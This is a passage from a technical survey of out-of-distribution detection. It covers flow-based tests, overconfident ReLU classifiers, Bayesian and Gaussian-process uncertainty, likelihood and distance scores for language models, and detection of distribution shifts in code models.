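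For faces under the CIFAR-10 model, the score was only 67.1%. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels, because enlarging the smaller images makes them blurry and easy to detect. In earlier work on another detector, shrinking the larger images rather than enlarging the smaller ones was enough to lower the AUROC for the same pair from 99.9% to 50.2%.

Signal in the Noise uses no encoder from another model and no OOD training data, but its gain comes from the latent coordinates the network has learned, not from the likelihood. Rotating all of a flow's latent vectors in the same way would not change any image's likelihood, and ID vectors would still be Gaussian. But a random rotation would spread the 55.4 in the example evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, and the vector would then pass both tests. The tests therefore rely on unfamiliar images happening to leave visible patterns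 in the learned coordinates.

That reliance also explains why the Anderson–Darling test wrongly flags some CIFAR-10 images as OOD. Even for these images, the flow leaves traces of large plain backgrounds in the latent vector. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network architecture is the cause. Calibration still controls the overall rate of false alarms if the calibration images are typical of the ID data, but the false alarms occur mainly on images with plain backgrounds.

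## Why classifiers can be certain about unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can give an unfamiliar image a confident label, just as a generative model can give it a high density. This happens for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. In many networks, the logits keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. Even correct label probabilities can mislead a detector, because they measure uncertainty about the label rather than how unfamiliar the input is. Epistemic uncertainty should distinguish the two, but it can disappear as the training set grows.

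### Confidence far from the training data

In the earlier example, two Gaussian classes are centred at −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1. Without the background features, the only input is x and the logit of the second class is 4x. The classifier's confidence in that class is 99.97% at the class's centre. At x = 10, it is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, even though the class's density there is e³² times lower than at its centre. The first class is even further away, so this confidence would be justified if the input had to come from one of the two classes, and it is misleading only if the input came from neither.

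Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks behave the same way. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many combinations of positive and zeroed units, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the network computes one such function in each.

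Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left, and it eventually stays in one region for good. There, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α v_k·x + a_k,

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes share the same v_k in a region, which is hard to imagine in a normally trained network. It also allows exceptions for a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie.

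Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. If we divide the logits in the example by 10, confidence reaches the same level at x = 100 instead of x = 10. Hein and colleagues argue that only a different architecture can remove the effect. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, for example, the logits are sums of terms like exp(−γd²), where d is the distance to a training example. Far from all the examples, these terms approach zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability.

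The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. To measure how far an input has to move, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they brought the scaled images back into the permitted range of pixel values, the networks were still more than 95% confident about nearly all of them. So networks can be highly confident about unfamiliar inputs within that range, at least for noise.

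They also tried two changes to training. One adds noise images and rewards the network for spreading probability evenly across the labels on them, much like outlier exposure. The other does the same but first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

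| OOD images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Noise | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |

Both changes greatly improve the detection of house numbers, but neither helps with CIFAR-100. Photographs of unfamiliar objects are much closer to the training images than noise is, so high confidence on them must have another cause. The theorem still holds after either kind of training. The CIFAR-10 network trained with altered noise reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 45.3.

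### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replied that it is enough to account for uncertainty about the weights. Their simplest method keeps the trained network and puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer, with the trained weights w̄ as its mean and a covariance Σ. For two classes and a feature vector φ, the average prediction is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with

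z = w̄ᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far from the data, the numerator and denominator of z both grow in proportion to the features, so z levels off. Its absolute value never exceeds ‖w̄‖/√((π/8)λ), where λ is the smallest variance that Σ gives the weights in any direction. The method doesn't move the boundary between two classes, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

If the weight of 4 in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 2, confidence can never exceed 96%, but it still rises with distance, from 95.1% at x = 2 to 96.0% at x = 10. A detector that ranks inputs by confidence would therefore put these two inputs in the same order as before, and the AUROC would not change. In a real network the ranking can change, because the weights are more uncertain in some directions than in others.

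Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 2,000. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the Bayesian last layer raised the AUROC on these images from 10.9% to 100%. On more ordinary OOD images, the AUROC rose only slightly, from 95.8% to 96.4% for house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% for scene photographs. They had also used noise images to choose the width of the prior over the weights, which makes the noise results somewhat less surprising.

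The theorem covers only two-class classifiers. When only some of the weights were treated as uncertain, a classifier of all ten MNIST digits still had an average confidence of 99.9% on the scaled noise, and the AUROC was 9.6%. An approximation that treated the weights of every layer as uncertain raised the AUROC to 97.3%.

Even with two classes, the limiting confidence can be close to 100%, because the standard deviation of the logit grows no faster than its mean. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) add the uncertainty from infinitely many further ReLU features. This extra variance is negligible near the training data but grows with the cube of the distance from them. In the one-dimensional example, the extra variance of the logit can be x³/3.

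| x | Ordinary confidence | Uncertain weight | With added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 96.0% | 91.3% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 96.1% | 52.8% |

Confidence now falls toward 50% as the input moves away from the training data, but at x = 10 it is still above 90%, higher than for a familiar input at x = 0.5. The guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite distance. A variant of the method also applies the added variance to the network's features to improve uncertainty closer to the data.

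### Ambiguous labels and unfamiliar inputs

In *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019) warned that a classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and certain about unknown ones. They trained a classifier on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST and set an entropy threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The threshold rejected only 18% of house numbers. Its highest rejection rate on the six OOD data sets was only 51%, for spectrograms of spoken digits. A version that averaged over sampled features and dropout passes rejected 48% of the house numbers and 97% of the spectrograms.

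Another of their classifiers also learned to reconstruct its input from a short code. With this network, entropy rejected 39% to 56% of each OOD data set, while a score based on distances between codes rejected 88% to 93%. The codes therefore distinguished most unfamiliar inputs from clothing, but much of that difference was lost in the label probabilities.

Li and colleagues document both kinds of mismatch on ImageNet. One is the AUROC of about 60%, mentioned earlier, for separating photographs that each show several ImageNet classes from ImageNet-OOD. If a photograph shows both a desk and a screen, a classifier should divide its probability between them, but it would be a mistake for a detector to flag the photograph as unfamiliar because of that split. The largest DINOv2 model was among the networks they examined, so broad pretraining does not remove this ambiguity.

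Softmax confidence, entropy, energy and the maximum logit all did about as well as chance at separating ImageNet images from close-ups of striped surfaces in the Textures data set. A network that recognises zebras partly by their stripes might respond this way, although Li and colleagues don't establish the cause. They also trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and tested it on images of dogs. It classified many dogs as trucks, with confidence in the same range as for real trucks.

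Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average, and the other three scores accepted more than 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence accepted 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model.

They attribute these errors to low uncertainty on OOD images, but FPR95 also depends on ambiguous ID images. Suppose the classifier's confidence is below 40% on 6% of ImageNet photographs. To accept 95% of all the ImageNet photographs, the threshold has to be below 40%, so an OOD photograph with a confidence of 50% also passes, even though the classifier is not certain about it. The high error rates therefore include both confident mistakes on OOD images and OOD images that pass because the threshold is low enough to keep ambiguous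 ID images.

For text, Li and colleagues used BART, a pretrained language model that had 96.3% accuracy on MNLI after fine-tuning. The OOD data were SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. The four scores accepted 95% to 96% of SNLI, as an uninformative score would. For QNLI, they report 83% to 88% in their table but more than 92% in their text.

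SNLI and MNLI have the same task and the same three labels, so a confident prediction on SNLI may well be correct. The QNLI result is more worrying because QNLI's task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and none of MNLI's three labels expresses that.

Using only the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition is an imperfect solution to the problem of ambiguous photographs, because in practice the decomposition doesn't fully separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Toure and Stephens cite earlier work in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty often rank inputs similarly. They also added errors to the training labels, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information responded to this noise more than their own per-class measure did, and both measures separated the two kinds of uncertainty much worse when the network was pretrained. Some response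 to label noise is reasonable, since noisy labels also provide less evidence about which model is right.

### More training data and less epistemic uncertainty

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs if only one plausible model remains, as in Li and colleagues' argument from unlimited ID data. In the one-dimensional classifier, a weight of 4 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a Bayesian limit on confidence of 83%. The standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples, so a hundred times as many similar examples would reduce it to about 0.4 and raise the limit to 99.99999%. The limit on confidence that Kristiadi and colleagues prove is therefore weakest for the classifiers with the most data, unless something else keeps the weights uncertain.

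Li and colleagues used a similar model in their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks. Its features came from a fixed ResNet-18, so only the linear layer's roughly 1,500 weights were uncertain. As the training set grew, the model became highly confident over more of the feature space.

This certainty is correct given the model's assumptions. If straight boundaries separate the three classes in these features, enough examples determine the boundaries everywhere, including in regions without examples. The remaining uncertainty is about whether the boundaries should be straight, and a distribution over the weights of a linear layer does not include it.

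### Models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

The strongest reply to Li and colleagues is that data determine a function only where there are data. Henning notes that the true relationship between inputs and labels is defined only for inputs that can occur, so in the earlier driving example, even unlimited recordings would not determine what the model should predict off the road.

Whether epistemic uncertainty remains for unfamiliar inputs depends on which functions the model allows. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) imagine a model with only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different predictions for every input. If g is true, enough training data rule out h, and epistemic uncertainty disappears for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues describe this situation.

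A third hypothesis could agree with g on all familiar inputs and with h on all others. No amount of ID data can distinguish it from g, because both predict the data equally well, so their relative probability stays at whatever it was before training. Suppose g and h predict opposite labels with certainty. If g and the third hypothesis started out equally probable, the mutual information on unfamiliar inputs stays at 0.693 nats. If g started out 99 times as probable, the mutual information stays at 0.056 nats. This difference comes entirely from the prior, the probability that each hypothesis had before training.

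The argument from unlimited data therefore doesn't apply to every model. But Bayesian methods have no general guarantee of being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, because someone has to choose a prior under which plausible functions disagree on those inputs. In a neural network, the architecture and the prior over weights together determine the prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, examine the priors over functions that result from common choices of architecture and weight prior.

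They use Gaussian processes, for which they can compute the uncertainty exactly. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before training. After training, the variance at x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σ_i β_i(x) k(x, x_i),

where the x_i are the training inputs and the weights β_i(x) depend on those inputs and on x, but not on the labels. With the RBF kernel, the same similarity exp(−d²/2) that SNGP applies to features at distance d, the variance starts at 1 everywhere. With one training example and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance falls to 0.09 at the example and 0.67 at a distance of 1, but stays at almost 1 at a distance of 3. The sum resembles a density estimate that places a bump on each training example, so D'Angelo and Henning describe the uncertainty as roughly a constant minus p(x).

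That description is imprecise, because the score indicates whether there are examples nearby much better than how many there are. With 100 training examples at the same point instead of one, the variance there falls from 0.09 to 0.001, a small change for a hundredfold increase in density. The variance at a distance of 3 hardly changes, however, so adding examples at one point does not create false certainty further away.

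Uncertainty outside the data also depends on how smooth the functions are. Functions drawn with an RBF kernel are so smooth that unlimited data on an interval would determine them everywhere, although uncertainty well outside the interval shrinks extremely slowly. With a rougher kernel, some of that uncertainty would never disappear.

### When the prior does not track density

An infinitely wide ReLU network, with a suitable prior over its weights, is also a Gaussian process, but its kernel behaves quite differently. With one hidden layer and no constant terms, the kernel is proportional to

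‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two inputs as seen from the origin. If they lie in the same direction, θ is 0 and their function values are perfectly correlated, however far apart they are. A single noise-free example at a distance of 1 from the origin therefore removes all uncertainty at a distance of 1,000 in the same direction. But at a distance of 1 in a perpendicular direction, much closer to the example, 90% of the original variance remains. Constant terms make the effect less extreme, but the kernel still depends on direction and size rather than distance alone.

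D'Angelo and Henning trained such models on points from two Gaussian clusters. The uncertainty of the RBF process followed the clusters much more closely than that of the ReLU process. Networks of ordinary width gave similar results with a slow sampling method chosen to limit approximation error, so poor approximation is unlikely to be the main cause. Networks with cosine units in place of ReLUs behaved much more like the RBF process. Changing only the prior over weights also greatly changed how uncertain the network was away from the data, even though both versions fitted the data well.

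In a test on pairs of MNIST digits, an infinitely wide ReLU network gave a familiar digit much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning chose the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain piece of clothing, so the comparison shows that the two ranges overlap but not how often such errors occur. They also caution that the RBF kernel's link with density will probably weaken badly as the number of input features grows. So choosing that kernel for raw images would not solve the problem.

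A prior that improves detection can make predictions worse. In another experiment, the true function was periodic. A periodic kernel had about half the test error of an RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training data because it continued the pattern there. This confidence is justified if the pattern does continue, but the inputs are still unfamiliar, and a detector based on the model's uncertainty would miss them.

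Other methods try to specify directly which functions the network should favour, but someone has to choose the inputs where this preference applies. D'Angelo and Henning compare that choice to training on OOD data, because it requires some idea of which unfamiliar inputs the network will see.

### When label uncertainty can stand in for unfamiliarity

Label uncertainty is a reasonable substitute for unfamiliarity when new inputs tend to fall between the known classes and familiar inputs rarely have ambiguous labels. For example, a request that a flight-booking system doesn't support may share words with several supported requests and lead to an uncertain prediction. If familiar labels are often ambiguous, disagreement among models is a better substitute than total entropy, but only if the models can differ in how they respond to the features that make an input unfamiliar. Training on more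 in-distribution data will largely remove that disagreement in a linear layer on fixed features, but may not in a flexible model.

Label uncertainty is a poor measure of unfamiliarity when an unfamiliar input has strong evidence for one known class, as when a network classified dogs as trucks. Feature collapse adds to the problem by giving unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones, so models that share those features make similar predictions. Label uncertainty also can't reveal a change in the source of the inputs if their labels remain clear.

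D'Angelo and Henning suggest checking a model by generating inputs for which its uncertainty is low and comparing them with the training data. If many of these inputs look nothing like the training data, low uncertainty is not evidence of familiarity. This check can reveal problems that a few OOD test sets would miss, but generating such inputs is much harder for images than for the two-dimensional examples D'Angelo and Henning use to demonstrate it.

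## Language models, which provide both scores

A classifier and a density model are usually separate networks, but an autoregressive language model can supply both kinds of score. It predicts each token from the ones before it, whether the token belongs to the user's prompt or to the model's reply. For a prompt x and a reply y,

log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

log p(y|x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

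The first sum is a likelihood score for the prompt. The second measures the model's confidence in its reply, as label probabilities do for a classifier. The two sums add up to log p(x, y).

Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives the words of "France capital be what city" probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.0005, 0.01 and 0.1. Their product is 10⁻¹². The words of "Who taught Shakespeare to read" get 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.2 and 0.05, for a product of 10⁻⁸.

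| Prompt | Probability of the prompt | Perplexity of the prompt | Most likely reply | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France capital be what city | 10⁻¹² | 251 | Paris | 95% |
| Who taught Shakespeare to read | 10⁻⁸ | 40 | John Shakespeare | 10% |

A low prompt likelihood can flag an oddly worded question that the model is able to answer, while a low reply probability can flag a fluent question whose answer nobody knows.

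### Why a reply can be uncertain

A reply can have a low probability just because there are many ways to word it. If a model gives "Paris" 50%, "It's Paris" 45% and a wrong answer 5%, the entropy is 0.86 nats over wordings but 0.20 over meanings. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) therefore groups sampled answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other.

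They also separate uncertainty that a clarifying question could remove. With Y for the answer, Z for what the user meant and Θ for the choice of model,

H(Y) = H(Y|Z, Θ) + I(Y; Z|Θ) + I(Y; Θ).

The last term is the usual epistemic part, and the first two split the aleatoric part. Suppose "Who won the race?" is equally likely to refer to either of two races with different winners, and every model predicts the correct winner of each with certainty. The entropy is 0.693 nats, all of it in the middle term. The system should ask which race the user means rather than reject the question as unfamiliar.

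To test this, Vashurin and colleagues deleted key sentences from reading passages and used a separate language model to guess what might be missing. With an ensemble of small Gemma 4 models, the middle term separated damaged passages from intact ones with an AUROC of 78%, compared with 52% for the epistemic term. For predicting wrong answers on intact passages, total entropy scored 76% and the epistemic term 66%. The ensemble members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of their fine-tuning examples, so they may have disagreed too little for this to be a fair test of the epistemic term.

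### Summaries and translations

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of OOD detection for generated text. Its models are now old and small, but later work still uses its tests. One model, PEGASUS, summarised BBC news articles in one sentence, and another translated English into French. Both model only p(y|x), the probability of the output given the input, so the experiments measure the perplexity of the output.

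Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with distances between embeddings, which are feature vectors for text. They averaged the encoder's final vectors over the input tokens, fitted a Gaussian to the averages from the training articles, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from each new input to that Gaussian. They did the same for outputs, using vectors from the decoder, which generates the text. A relative version subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text, which works like a likelihood ratio against a background model.

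The table gives AUROCs for the summariser.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Input distance | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Relative input distance | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Relative output distance | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The summariser tended to be more certain about its CNN and Daily Mail summaries than about its BBC ones. One reason may be a common failure in which it wrote only "All images are copyrighted" for some CNN articles, since a stock sentence can be easy to predict even when it is useless as a summary.

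In translation, perplexity scored between 34% and 66% on nine OOD collections. The relative input distance scored 80% to 97% on eight of them but only 39% on the ninth, a set of legal texts. Those texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other collection did, and the model translated them well, so failing to flag them did little harm.

Ren and colleagues then tested which score predicts the quality of the output. They had human raters grade 400 summaries from four collections and used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to measure how well each score's ranking agreed with the raters' ranking.

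| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity helped rank summaries of familiar articles, but its τ fell to 0.068 on chat dialogues. The distance had almost no value within the BBC articles and did better when the sources varied. Ren and colleagues combined the two scores by converting each to a percentile and adding them, so a summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 120. The combined score was a better guide across all four collections, but with a τ of about 0.4, it still ranked many good summaries below bad ones.

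Recent work has improved distance scores more than perplexity scores. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same summariser and four of the OOD collections. Output perplexity averaged an AUROC of 64%, and the input distance averaged 88%. Their method reached 99% by replacing the average over tokens.

They give an example in which averaging hides the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Each familiar text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Attention pooling weights each token vector z in proportion to exp(β w·z), where w is a learned direction and β sets how strongly the weights differ. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have w·z of about 2 and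 −2 and get weights of about 98% and 2%, so their weighted average of w·z is about 1.93. The unfamiliar tokens both have w·z of about 0, so their average is also about 0, and the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

Translation remains hard. The new method's FPR95 was still 70%, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many organisations take a general language model, called the base model, and fine-tune it on their own documents. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the pair as a detector:

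log S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x).

A high value of S suggests that a text is out-of-distribution. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on legal documents. A legal text of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of −300 nats under the base model and −220 under the fine-tuned one. A recipe of 50 tokens has −125 and −135. The fine-tuned model gives the recipe a higher likelihood than the legal text because the recipe is shorter, but log S, the base model's log-likelihood minus the fine-tuned model's, is −80 for the legal text and +10 for the recipe.

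The base model approximates p(x|OOD), the missing numerator of the ideal density ratio. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is a much better guess than the uniform distribution that a raw likelihood score implicitly assumes. Most unfamiliar inputs to a language model are still meaningful language, not the random strings that a uniform distribution over characters would produce.

The base model has seen legal documents too, but in theory this does not affect the ranking. If a share π of the base model's distribution consists of legal text and the rest matches the OOD text, then

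p_base(x) / p(x) = π + (1 − π) p(x|OOD) / p(x),

which rises whenever the ideal ratio rises. In practice, both models are approximations, and the rest of human language may not resemble the OOD text that a particular system receives.

When long newsgroup posts were in-distribution and short film reviews were OOD, the raw likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.8%, while the likelihood ratio reached 100%. Part of this gain comes from cancelling the effect of length, and dividing by the number of tokens would also reduce that effect. The ratio also helped with chatbot requests, whose lengths should differ less. On the data set with 150 kinds of request, it raised the AUROC from 82% to 92%, though a distance computed on features trained with the request labels reached 98%.

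Zhang and colleagues tested spam detection with models fine-tuned only on legitimate messages. On Enron emails, the likelihood ratio scored 99% and the raw likelihood 72%, but on text messages the ratio scored 87% and the raw likelihood 96%. The base model is a poor stand-in for text-message spam because such spam often contains deliberate misspellings and so looks less like ordinary language. When they replaced the base model with one fine-tuned on examples of spam, the ratio scored 100%.

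Short questions are harder because they contain little evidence of their source. Zhang and colleagues therefore also computed the ratio for the fine-tuned model's answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics calculated 60% of 50 states and answered 30. The table gives AUROCs for detecting general yes-or-no questions.

| Ratio computed on | Mathematics model | Law model |
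|---|---|---|
| The question | 13.0% | 38.7% |
| The reply, given the question | 75.1% | 13.1% |
| The question and reply together | 63.6% | 26.9% |
| The reply alone | 61.4% | 88.8% |

Only the ratio computed on the reply alone stayed above 50% in all the tests described in detail. The ratio computed on the reply given the question was the best choice for the mathematics model but badly wrong for the law model, so a user would need some OOD questions to choose a score safely.

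### What counts as unfamiliar to a broadly trained model

Anyone can look up the training data of a CIFAR-10 image classifier. But Vashurin and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would be OOD for a modern language model, because its training data are vast and often undisclosed. They therefore tested their epistemic term for OOD detection on images instead.

Other papers try to restore the original definition. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple generated stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typing errors. These errors are almost certainly new to this model, though a model trained on the web would have seen them. *OODBench* (2026) estimates how much a set of test images overlaps with the training data of open vision-language models, and finds an overlap of at most 5% for most of these models. It argues that the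 same is true of closed models, for which nobody outside the companies can measure the overlap.

It is more practical to define OOD relative to something the user can inspect. One option is the fine-tuning data, and the likelihood ratio suits this definition. Another is the task. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) defines OOD by the scope of an AI agent, meaning the requests its operator wants it to handle. A third option is competence, where an input is OOD if the model can't respond to it well.

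These definitions disagree. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on formal questions about tenancy law so that it can advise tenants.

| Input | Resembles the fine-tuning data | Within the task | Model can answer well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a soup recipe | No | No | Yes |
| A tenancy question in text-message slang | No | Yes | Yes |
| A formal question about a rule passed last week | Yes | Yes | No |

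A likelihood ratio would probably flag both the recipe and the slang, and one of those flags would be a false alarm if the aim is to enforce the task. It would probably accept the question about the new rule. Reply uncertainty might flag that question, but not if the model confidently gives the old rule. Avoiding wrong answers depends on competence, but competence depends on the model as well as the input, so it can change when the model improves even if the inputs stay the same.

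Shaheen and Mendelson built their detector for the task definition. They use sparse autoencoders to find the ten most active features in each layer of a Gemma 2 model, and count how often one feature follows another from layer to layer on in-scope requests. A request is suspicious if its transitions are rare. In a simpler version of the method, checking pairs of features in neighbouring layers gave an average AUROC of 92%, compared with 84% for checking each layer separately. They report results on several data sets comparable to those of the fine-tuned-to-base ratio, which they treat as the strongest existing method, without fine-tuning the language model. But the smaller Gemma model did badly on the 150 kinds of chatbot request. They suggest that such narrow categories share too many features.

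### Changes in software

Code can be used to test whether detection tracks competence, since evaluators can often check the output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five code models on seven tasks and then changed the programs. The changes affected names and other tokens, syntax, the author, the period or the programming language. For several tasks, they rewrote programs in ways meant to preserve what the code does, so these rewrites are background shifts for a task such as finding bugs.

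The next table gives average AUROCs. The likelihood here is that of the correct output given the input, not of the input itself.

| What changed | Classification: softmax confidence | Classification: feature distance | Generation: likelihood | Generation: token entropy | Generation: feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and other tokens | 57.1% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 55.9% | 54.8% |
| Syntax | 55.6% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 42.9% | 63.3% |
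| Author | 51.4% | 51.5% | – | – | – |
| Period | 51.0% | 55.5% | 53.2% | 51.9% | 67.6% |
| Programming language | – | – | 99.3% | 84.7% | 68.4% |

No score is best in every case. The likelihood score that reached 99.3% can't be computed in practice, because it requires the correct output. Token entropy, which measures uncertainty at each step of the output, reached 84.7% and is a more realistic comparison. The change of language also did by far the most damage, cutting the share of exactly correct translations by more than 64 percentage points.

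Shi and colleagues conclude that a shift that lowers performance is not necessarily detectable. On one set of Python programs, changes in syntax lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points, yet no detector averaged above 59% on syntax changes in classification. That average also covers data sets where accuracy hardly changed or rose, so detection may have been better on the programs where accuracy fell. Still, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar programs, no classification detector caught more than 16% of the changed ones on average for any kind of shift.

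In code search, changing names made it much harder for the models to find Python code that matched a written description. The similarity of the best match detected these changes with an AUROC of 87%, but the entropy of the ranking scored 49%. One explanation is that the new names lowered the similarity of all the candidates by about the same amount. The softmax would cancel such a drop, as it does when all of a classifier's logits change equally.

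The study did not include large decoder-only models, the kind used in current coding assistants. These models are trained on far more code, so renamed variables may affect them less, and the detection figures may not apply to them.
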